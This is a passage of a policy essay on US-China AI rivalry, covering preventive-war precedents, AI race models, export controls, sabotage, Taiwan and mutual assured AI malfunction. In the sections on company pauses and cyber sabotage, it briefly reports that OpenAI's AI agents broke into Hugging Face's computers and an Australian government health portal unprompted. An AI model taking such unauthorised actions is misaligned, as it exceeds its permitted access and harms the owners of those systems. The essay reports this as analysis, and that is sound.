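Nuclear programmes are the best available test of these ideas, because governments often knew that a rival was developing a bomb early enough to consider an attack. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe one case in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President John F. Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb, and in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest. American officials studied options that included air strikes and sabotage.

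In 1964, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the military risks and political costs of an attack. That September, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American strike. As in the example where the declining country's chance falls only to 45 percent, they judged the shift unwelcome but tolerable. China tested its first bomb a month later. It used uranium rather than the plutonium the Americans had expected, so they had misunderstood an important part of the programme they had considered destroying.

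Israel made the opposite choice in June 1981, when eight of its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Israeli leaders thought an Iraqi bomb could threaten their country's existence. Israel lost no aircraft, and Iraq was already at war with Iran and had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The long-term effect is disputed. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build nuclear weapons, and that the attack led it to start a determined secret programme to build them. Defenders of the strike reply that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, when its defeat in the Gulf War brought in inspectors who dismantled the programme.

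Iran's programme was larger, more dispersed and partly underground. Israel attacked it on 13 June 2025, and nine days later the United States bombed three of its main sites. Israel called its attack pre-emptive, but "preventive" is the better description because American intelligence had said in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Before the attacks, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, and afterwards inspectors could not establish where it was. In an early assessment, American intelligence estimated that the attacks had delayed the programme by only months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. The attacks evidently did not settle the conflict, since American forces were conducting operations in Iran again in 2026.

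A preventive attack may not be worthwhile if it delays the shift in power only briefly. In the worked example, suppose that attacking secured half of the prize for two years and nothing afterwards. The attack would be worth 0.5 + 0.45 − 1 = −0.05, less than the 1 available from peace. It would have to secure that half for at least five years to be worthwhile. A country that would suffer little from attacking may accept a shorter delay and plan to attack again, as Israel could against Iran. The United States and China could not repeatedly bomb each other with so little harm to themselves.

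Governments have considered prevention more often than they have chosen it. These are some of the best-known cases:

| Programme | Who considered attacking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | United States | No attack |
| China, 1963–64 | United States | No attack |
| China, 1969 | Soviet Union | No attack |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Reactor destroyed |
| Pakistan, early 1980s | India | No attack |
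| North Korea, 1994 | United States | No attack |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel | Reactor destroyed |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States | Sites bombed |

Only three of these eight episodes led to an attack, and all three targets were regional powers without nuclear weapons. The list is incomplete, partly because governments keep such discussions secret, so the true share may be lower. Nine countries built nuclear weapons after the United States did, and nobody attacked any of their programmes before they had the bomb. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found that governments were more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, a country's nuclear programme if they had recently fought that country or if it was highly autocratic.

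The 1969 case is probably the closest parallel to a contest over AI between the United States and China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border that March, China had a few nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union was far stronger. Soviet officials asked foreign governments how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack. If a superpower hesitated to attack such a small arsenal, the United States and China should be much more reluctant to attack each other today.

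However, a Chinese bomb in 1969 did not threaten the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate. A government that believed a rival's AI would soon remove its ability to retaliate would face a greater loss than Soviet leaders accepted. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think a government would be most likely to take a similar risk over AI if it had clear evidence that its rival's systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion.

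## How the size and direction of a lead change the risks

A country that is far ahead in AI can slow down to make its systems safe without losing its lead, but its rival has more to fear and so more reason to attack. When two countries are nearly level, neither has much reason to attack, but slowing down would put either one's position at risk. A change in the size of a lead can therefore make an AI accident less likely and a war more likely, or the reverse. Formal models of AI races mostly cover accidents, while the commitment problem explains the danger of war.

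### Why a close race is less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0, so when e is 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

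Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety of s, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s to it on average. Or it can cut its own safety to just under s − Δ and win, which is worth about s − Δ. It prefers to accept defeat if

s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it sets its safety level s to Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, or chooses complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 gives an 80 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.6 cuts it to 40 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a 60 percent chance. Teams that are exactly level give up all safety, even if they dislike each other only slightly.

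More information about capabilities can increase the danger. Suppose enmity is 1 and each of two teams is equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety of 0.5, where a better chance of winning is no longer worth a higher risk of disaster. If they know both capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead, which averages one third, so the average risk of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. Informed teams are safer only when the lead is more than 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. More teams also increase the danger, as five uninformed teams would each choose a safety of 0.2.

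These results depend on strong assumptions, including that there is one race with one winner and that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that giving every team a payoff of 0 after a disaster assumes the disaster harms them all equally. A team that expected to suffer less than the others would take more risks. The model also leaves out theft and war, so a wider lead can only make things safer in it. It also assumes that the leader always wants to use its lead to improve safety. At an enmity of 1, the leader uses its whole lead this way and finishes barely ahead.

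### Decisive races and the effect of information

In that model, even a tiny advantage guarantees victory. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study races in which a small lead may not guarantee victory. They call a race more decisive if a small lead in performance gives a larger probability of victory, and they find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

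The more decisive a race is, the stronger the temptation to cut corners to get ahead. In one common formula for contests, a side that performs 10 percent better than its rival wins with probability 1.1^r / (1.1^r + 1), where r measures how decisive the contest is. If r is 1, the probability is 52 percent, so cutting corners to gain that 10 percent achieves little. If r is 10, the probability is 72 percent, and the temptation is much stronger. A government that expects AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage believes it is in a very decisive race.

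Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that states compete less when they learn their capabilities are far apart, but have more reason to cut corners when they learn they are close. Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models currently range from almost nothing to about eight months, so better measurement could either calm the race or make it worse.

### When two countries both choose to hurry

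*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models when two equally placed countries would speed up AGI development. Each country chooses either a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one country builds AGI and receives a benefit A, while the other receives a benefit B from adopting the technology later. Both countries hold the same beliefs about the benefits and risks.

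In a simplified example with invented numbers, let A be 10 and B be 2, and suppose both countries lose C if AGI comes from an accelerated programme. The two countries are equally likely to be first if they make the same choice, but a country that accelerates alone is certain to be first.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Own payoff if C = 3 | Own payoff if C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 6 | 6 |
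| Accelerated | Baseline | 7 | 5 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | −1 | −3 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 3 | 1 |

If C is 3, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 3, although they could each have had 6. If C is 5, each country should do what it expects its rival to do, whether that is being careful or accelerating. Abraham and colleagues similarly conclude that if the perceived risks exceed the advantage of being first, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

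If a country is sure its rival will accelerate, the prospect of a worse disaster gives it no reason to hold back. Accelerating yields 6 − C and holding back yields 2 − C, so accelerating is better by 4 however large C is. This is because a second hurried programme adds nothing to the danger in this example. If two hurried programmes were more dangerous than one, a large enough C would make it worth holding back even while the rival accelerated. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar trap, in which players race regardless of the size of the catastrophe.

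The result also changes if one country starts behind. Suppose C is 5 and the trailing country is certain to come second if both are careful, which gives it 2. If accelerating gives it an even chance of overtaking a careful leader, it can expect 3.5 (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2). It therefore accelerates at a risk that would have kept it careful if the two countries had started level.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reach a similar result in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), which models states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state uses the risky technology only if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly close behind, it cuts corners to try to gain an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A moderate lead can therefore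 be more dangerous than no lead, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' formula implies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the idea that trailing competitors take more risks, but its human volunteers were playing a game with far lower stakes than governments face.

### The case for a lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic believes the United States and its allies could secure a lead over China of 12 to 24 months, roughly two to three times the average gap that Epoch AI measured up to 2025. Anthropic argues that if American and Chinese models were nearly level, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. With the longer lead, China would not match a 2028 American breakthrough until 2029 or 2030, which would give democracies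 time to set the rules.

Anthropic thinks such a lead could last because companies with more chips can run more experiments and discover better methods, which they can use to make further progress. But if China expected the gap to keep growing for this reason, it would have more cause to act early. Anthropic's scenario describes the American advantage as a deterrent to aggression and leaves out any Chinese attempt to stop that advantage from growing.

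A lead over China also does little to reduce competition at home. An American company's closest competitors are usually other American companies, and on Epoch AI's index they overtake one another every few months. A national lead of 24 months could leave each company under almost as much pressure as before. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. American companies would have to slow down together, or their government would have to make them, to use a national lead for safety.

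### Would a leader spend its lead on safety?

Events in 2026 give only limited support to the idea that it would. Trump played down Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down. Rendall and colleagues report that his administration and other critics of regulation cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. They also report that the administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intend. In August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the government and six technology companies signed in late September, covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary.

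Companies have accepted some delay after visible failures. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's computers. Two weeks is about 7 percent of a seven-month lead. The pause shows that a leading company will slow down for safety, but it is little evidence of whether one would do so for a year, or before anything had gone wrong.

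Company policies suggest that competition affects safety. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they may relax their safeguards if others do. He notes that outside testers now typically get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He attributes the change partly to better testing procedures and partly to competition. This supports Anthropic's claim that close races are bad for safety, but it does not show that companies would restore the longer delays if further ahead.

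The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for the hope that a country with a large lead in AI would slow down. The United States began building an atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944, American investigators had evidence that Germany was not close to building one, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered, but the project did not slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned when the German threat disappeared, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The United States was still at war with Japan, so it still had a use for the bomb. A country that led in AI would also have reasons to keep improving it besides staying ahead, including profit, medicine and military power.

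### The case against racing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They argue that these assumptions make racing a mistake, because China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the United States finished.

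They think the United States could avoid a high risk of war in only three ways. China might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The United States might hide its progress, but other countries could notice the data centres, the electricity use and the movements of researchers. Or China might think it had a good enough chance of winning, but that would require a race so close that the United States had no time for safety.

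If China can steal the American models, the United States loses its lead, but preventing the theft gives China more reason to attack. Strict security might also drive away talented researchers and concentrate the project in fewer places, where it would be easier to destroy.

A decisive advantage would probably require AI to improve so quickly that nobody else could keep up. Katzke and Futerman point out that developers would then have the least time to learn how to control it. Methods that worked on one model might fail on its much more capable successor a few months later. A country with a one-year lead might therefore have to solve its hardest safety problems while its AI was changing fastest. Even if it succeeded, whoever controlled the AI could overwhelm democratic institutions at home.

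They conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as the other also shows restraint. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and restraint alone 0. If the rival shows restraint with probability p, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better if p is more than one ninth, or about 11 percent. But in the earlier example with C = 5, a country would have to be more than 80 percent sure that its rival would show restraint. Imperfect monitoring could therefore be enough to prevent a race, but only if both governments think a race would be terrible.

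The argument against racing to superintelligence does not apply to everyone who wants a lead. A country can seek a general technological advantage without joining that race. And a government that thinks it can win without losing control of the AI may prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, which would put it back in a prisoner's dilemma.

Rendall and colleagues also oppose racing, and identify three risks. The United States could lose the race. The race could lead to war, for instance by tempting a weaker country to automate its nuclear launch decisions, or by making escalation more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, where companies make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Finally, humanity could lose control of AI, because racing takes time and money from safety research and makes countries more secretive.

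They are especially concerned that the least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone. If five developers each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and their mistakes were independent, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one made that mistake. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of the three, also argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

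A wider American lead would make the United States less likely to lose to China, but it could make war more likely. It would help developers keep control of AI only if they used the extra time to work on that problem. Someone who mainly fears war may therefore prefer a narrower lead than someone who mainly fears a Chinese victory, who may want the widest lead possible.

### Four kinds of lead

The direction of a lead matters as well as its size, because it determines which country loses by waiting.

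| Lead | The leader is tempted to | The rival is tempted to | Who argues this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and stable | Cut safety to stay ahead | Cut safety to overtake | Armstrong and colleagues; Anthropic |
| Wide and growing | Rely on its strength in disputes | Steal, sabotage or attack | Katzke and Futerman |
| Wide but shrinking | Hurry, or attack while it is stronger | Wait, then gamble as it gets close | Burdette and Demelash; *Safety Not Guaranteed* |
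| Unknown | Hurry in case the rival is close | Prepare for the worst | Kreps |

When a lead is narrow and stable, neither country expects to become helpless, so neither has a strong reason to attack. The main danger is an accident. The current gap of several months is closest to this case, although analysts disagree about whether it is stable.

When a lead is **wide and growing**, the leader has time to be careful, and the rival may be too far behind to gain anything by skipping precautions. Accidents are therefore less likely, but the rival's chances in a war get worse every month. The speed of the change also matters, because a rival could adapt if a 12-month gap grew to 15 months over three years, but might panic if the gap tripled in one year.

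When a lead is **wide but shrinking**, the rival can wait. If it is 12 months behind and gains three months a year, it will draw level in four years without fighting. The leader loses by waiting and might attack to keep a monopoly on AGI, as Burdette and Demelash suggest. It could also take a less drastic step, such as tightening export controls. If *Safety Not Guaranteed* is right about hostile rivals, accidents become more likely as the rival gets close enough to gamble, and less likely again once it catches up.

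When the lead is unknown, two governments could find it harder to keep to a slower pace, because neither could tell whether the other was keeping a promise to slow down. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities create the same difficulty for two competing firms. Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance about capabilities makes teams safer, but the teams in their model know how likely each capability is and cannot go to war. Real governments may each assume the worst, or each think they would win.

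A moderate lead might make it easiest to reach a deal. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study an arrangement in which the country behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, this can prevent a race only if the lead is neither too large nor too small. This may be because a close rival would rather keep its chance of winning, while a leader far ahead would see little need to share. If very hostile countries don't reach a deal, however, a moderate lead may be worse than a small or large one.

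### Whether faster development could bring clarity

Kreps favours a faster race because she fears the ambiguous period before AGI more than AGI itself. She expects that period to last another 15 to 30 years and compares it to 1945–62, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten the period. AGI might then help governments predict how an opponent would interpret a blockade or sanctions, so fewer crises would start from a misunderstanding.

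She assumes that governments could see signs of each other's progress, such as published test results and the amount of compute each side used. She acknowledges that a country that shared this information could be at a disadvantage if its rival kept secrets. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to encourage secrecy, so a faster race would probably make this problem worse.

Even if countries knew exactly who was ahead, the risks might not fall. A country could learn that it was almost level and cut back on safety, or learn that it was about to fall too far behind to catch up and attack. Faster progress would also worsen the commitment problem. The Cold War may have become more stable after 1962 mainly because of spy satellites, direct communication between leaders, and submarines that could survive an attack. Those examples support Kreps's case for openness much more than her case for speed.

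### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The evidence that China is racing is stronger if "racing" means competing for general leadership in AI. Anthropic reports that China has invested tens of billions of dollars in AI and chips, and that Chinese military strategists see AI as a way to catch up with and eventually surpass the American armed forces. It also cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that AGI would be only a step towards superintelligence.

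There is much less evidence that the Chinese government is staking its resources on reaching superintelligence first. Its AI+ Initiative focuses on using AI throughout the economy. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. They also note that much of the lobbying that promotes the idea of a race comes from technology companies, which may benefit from policies that treat China as a threat. China also has only about a fifth of the computing power of the United States, so it would struggle to win an all-out race.

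A secret Chinese programme remains possible, but might be hard to hide completely. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb. If leading Chinese researchers suddenly stopped publishing, or the government moved most of the country's best chips into one project, that would be better evidence of a race than speeches about AI leadership. The public evidence so far suggests that China wants to be a leading AI power, and probably the leading one, but has not committed itself to a race to superintelligence.

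### Mistaken beliefs about the gap

A government that wrongly believes its rival is racing can start a race. In the example with C = 5, a government that is 85 percent sure its rival is being careful will be careful too. If an exaggerated intelligence report lowers its confidence to 75 percent, it will accelerate, and its rival will do the same once it notices. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other.

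Something like this happened in the late 1950s, when many American politicians and officials believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By autumn 1961, satellite photographs had helped show that it had only a handful and that the United States was ahead. The United States still deployed about a thousand new land-based missiles during the 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the American lead.

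Mistakes about AI could be harder to correct, because satellites cannot photograph a model's abilities. American officials who relied on CAISI's tests might think the United States was eight months ahead, while Chinese officials who relied on public benchmarks might think China was almost level. If American officials overestimated their lead, they might delay safety work until it was too late, and Chinese officials who made the same mistake might consider sabotage or an attack to stop an advantage that did not exist.

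## Forms a US-China conflict over AI could take, and ways to avoid one

A government that fears its rival's lead in AI has many options short of war. It can withhold chips or minerals, copy the rival's models, or sabotage its computers. More severe forms of conflict include strikes on data centres, a war over Taiwan and the use of nuclear weapons. The milder actions could continue for decades without escalating, but each could also convince the other side that escalation was coming.

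### Chips and minerals

The United States uses export controls to stop its lead from shrinking. In November 2026 the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy with an American licence, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. That month Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips", as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. He also suggested that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once better ones had replaced them. This policy would keep China's chip supply a few years behind, which would matter more if AI progress sped up.

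On 16 November the Commerce Department tried to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the new rule requires a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

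China's strongest countermeasure is its control of rare earths, a group of metals that go into electric motors, missiles and chipmaking equipment. China refines roughly nine-tenths of the world's supply. It has suspended some of its export restrictions under a trade truce that ends on 10 January 2027. The American government complains that China has not eased access to supplies as much as it promised, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). American agencies have warned companies that they could lose their assets in China under new Chinese rules if they obey American export controls.

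A government that expects a lead in AI to be decisive will accept large losses to keep its rival behind. Both sides are restrained because each still needs things the other sells. Export controls gradually weaken that restraint by pushing the target to make those things itself. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few Nvidia H200 chips because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was many years behind.

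Export restrictions have contributed to war before. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off oil to Japan, which had less than two years' supply, and Japanese leaders decided to fight before it ran out. China is in a much less desperate position, because a shortage of chips slows its AI development but does not stop its ships and aircraft from moving. Its position would be more like Japan's if Chinese leaders came to believe that compute would soon decide which country dominated the other.

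### Espionage and copied models

The larger a country's lead in AI, the more its rivals gain by stealing its models. Theft seldom leads to war, because most governments spy and expect others to. It might even make war less likely. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a country that can keep stealing its rival's models may never fall far enough behind to need an attack. But China has much less compute than the US, so it might be unable to keep up even with the same models.

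Spying becomes more dangerous when the victim mistakes it for sabotage. An intruder who can copy a model may also be able to damage it, and engineers who find the intruder cannot easily tell which was intended. Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that states break into each other's networks partly for defence, but look as if they are preparing to attack. An American laboratory that found Chinese spies in its systems just before an important training run might reasonably fear sabotage.

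### Sabotage of computer systems

Cyber sabotage would be most tempting to a country that saw its rival's lead growing and could not catch up by copying. It kills few people, and the attacker can deny responsibility. Around 2009–10, a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran did not go to war over the attack, but it replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium.

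Sabotaging AI might have a similarly brief effect, because developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from one. The attacker would also have to expect retaliation against its own data centres, banks or power grid.

Deniability is also dangerous because a government may blame the wrong culprit. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems without anyone ordering them to, including an Australian government health data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately.

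### Attacks on data centres

A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an open act of war against a nuclear power. A government would probably consider it only if it believed its rival was about to become unbeatable and quieter methods had failed. Destroying a data centre would delay the rival longer than interrupting a training run, since a new one takes years to build. But both countries have many data centres, so destroying only a few might achieve little.

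Fear of retaliation is the main restraint on attacking data centres. It is particularly strong because the same data centres may serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, so the victim could see a strike as the start of a much wider war. An attack on American compute would carry the greatest risk of war if it hit American soil. According to KJZZ, Trump has said he will not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he carried this out, more American compute would be in the United States.

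### Taiwan

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy that China claims as its territory. Nvidia designs AI chips, and TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, makes them, mostly in Taiwan. In *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips. Their 2024 update put Taiwan's share at 69 percent in 2022 and forecast that it would fall to 47 percent in 2032 as companies built factories in the United States and elsewhere.

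Many people think this dependence protects Taiwan, an idea known as the "silicon shield". China's own electronics industry uses Taiwanese chips, and the United States has a strong reason to defend the factories. China could not just capture the factories and keep them running, because they need foreign machines, materials and software as well as their own engineers. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of world output.

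Export controls may weaken Taiwan's silicon shield, because China loses less in a war if it already cannot buy the best chips. Suppose the United States has 75 units of compute and China has 15, in line with Segal's estimates. In a peaceful year, the United States adds 60 units, 54 of them from Taiwan, and China adds 8, 2 of them from Taiwan. The totals become 135 and 23, a ratio of 5.9 to 1. If a war stopped Taiwan's exports for that year, the totals would be 81 and 21, or 3.9 to 1. A Chinese government alarmed by a growing American lead might therefore see some advantage in a war. But China would still be well behind in compute and would be fighting the United States.

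AI could also affect the timing of an attack on Taiwan. Chinese leaders would have a reason to attack early if they expected better American AI to make Taiwan easier to defend, but they could wait if they expected China's drones and targeting to improve faster. The prospect of a very damaging failure restrains them in either case. Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) ran a war game of a Chinese invasion 24 times for *The First Battle of the Next War*. In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft.

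A war over Taiwan could easily start for reasons unrelated to AI. China has claimed the island since 1949, and there were crises in 1954–55, 1958 and 1995–96, long before the AI race. A Taiwanese declaration of independence, a collision at sea or a Chinese leader's desire for unification could each start a war. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese account of their meeting in Shenzhen in November, covers AI and Taiwan as separate subjects. It reports that Xi asked the United States to avoid major disruptions over Taiwan, and that Trump said his country did not support Taiwanese independence. An agreement that ended the AI race would leave this dispute unresolved.

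A war that began for other reasons could still spread to AI. Delaney notes that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish to Chinese leaders if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

### Nuclear escalation

An AI lead could most directly cause a nuclear war by making the rival fear that the leading country will soon be able to destroy its nuclear forces. A government with that fear might use its weapons before it loses them, but one that trusts its ability to retaliate has little reason to strike first.

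Escalation from a conventional war may be more likely. James Acton argues in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that some radars, satellites and command networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If American cyberattacks disabled Chinese radars during a war over Taiwan, Chinese leaders might think a nuclear strike was coming. A wide American lead in military AI would make this misreading more likely, because Chinese leaders would not know what else the United States could do.

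In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to *APEC Summit* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin declared in Shenzhen two years later that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks. The declaration repeats a principle all three governments had already accepted, and they have yet to agree on any new limits.

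### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They expect states to respond to any rival's bid for AI dominance by disabling the rival's AI projects, first through covert or cyber operations and if necessary by force. They argue that no state would make such a bid knowing this. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself.

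They present MAIM both as a prediction and as something governments should strengthen. Delaney breaks the prediction into three premises, using the United States as the leader and China as the rival:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months.
3. If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war.

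He gives the premises probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance that all three hold is about 25 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). His figures also imply a 17 percent chance that China acts effectively and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), which might be much more dangerous than no attempt at deterrence. These are one researcher's judgements, but someone can find each premise likely and still expect MAIM to fail.

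China can respond in time to an American intelligence explosion only if it notices one is happening. Delaney thinks it probably would, because American laboratories are poorly protected against spies and an intelligence explosion would probably take months or years. But a sudden algorithmic breakthrough could surprise China. Even a government with excellent spies could misjudge what the technology would do, since predicting the effects of something unprecedented is harder than tracking its development. Delaney also says that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence.

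**Thresholds.** Because AI tends to improve in small steps, the United States could expand its data centres and training runs without any one step provoking China. Delaney collects answers to this and other objections, partly from a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. One answer is that a threat can deter without a clear line. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its drones, but that uncertainty makes it more cautious. Another is that China could reveal its limits gradually, starting with minor sabotage and leaving time to negotiate.

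Ambiguity is less reassuring for the country issuing the threat. If China's leaders were unsure when the decisive moment would come, they might act too early. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised this risk in a 2025 response to MAIM. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr quotes their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's progress with near-paranoid intensity.

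The United States could try to protect its AI development from Chinese sabotage by moving it underground or spreading it across many sites. Defenders of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) reply that the most powerful computers are in a few large facilities, and that protecting them would take years and a lot of money, during which China might catch up. Fear of undetected tampering could also make the American armed forces unwilling to trust their own models. This reply is strong today, but it depends on AI continuing to need huge concentrations of chips.

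**Escalation.** China might hold back from attacking because it would expect fierce retaliation, and the United States might not believe Chinese threats because many past Chinese "final warnings" came to nothing. Gradual escalation could make the threats more believable, but it would require several rounds of attacks between nuclear powers, and any round could go wrong. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr add that a country might be able to block its rival's attack if it reached superintelligence before the attack came, which would encourage it to develop superintelligence faster.

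Mazarr also thinks the analogy with nuclear deterrence is backwards. The Cold War was relatively stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Hendrycks and his co-authors are more convincing when they predict that a frightened government would consider sabotage than when they claim that this would produce a lasting balance.

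Whether governments should want MAIM depends on what they think would happen without it. Suppose someone values a future that the United States and China share at 70, one that the United States dominates at 100, and disaster at 0. Suppose they also think humans have an 80 percent chance of keeping control of AI if sabotage forces both countries to slow down, and a 50 percent chance if the United States races ahead. The slowdown then has an expected value of 56, and the race has one of 50. But the race is better if trying to enforce the slowdown has more than about an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophic war. A person who cared less about American dominance would accept a higher risk of war.

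The two views lead to opposite advice about data centres. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM would want them to stay visible and vulnerable, far from cities, so that rivals could disable them with few deaths. People who prefer an American lead would want to protect the data centres and promise severe retaliation.

### Decisions faster than people can make them

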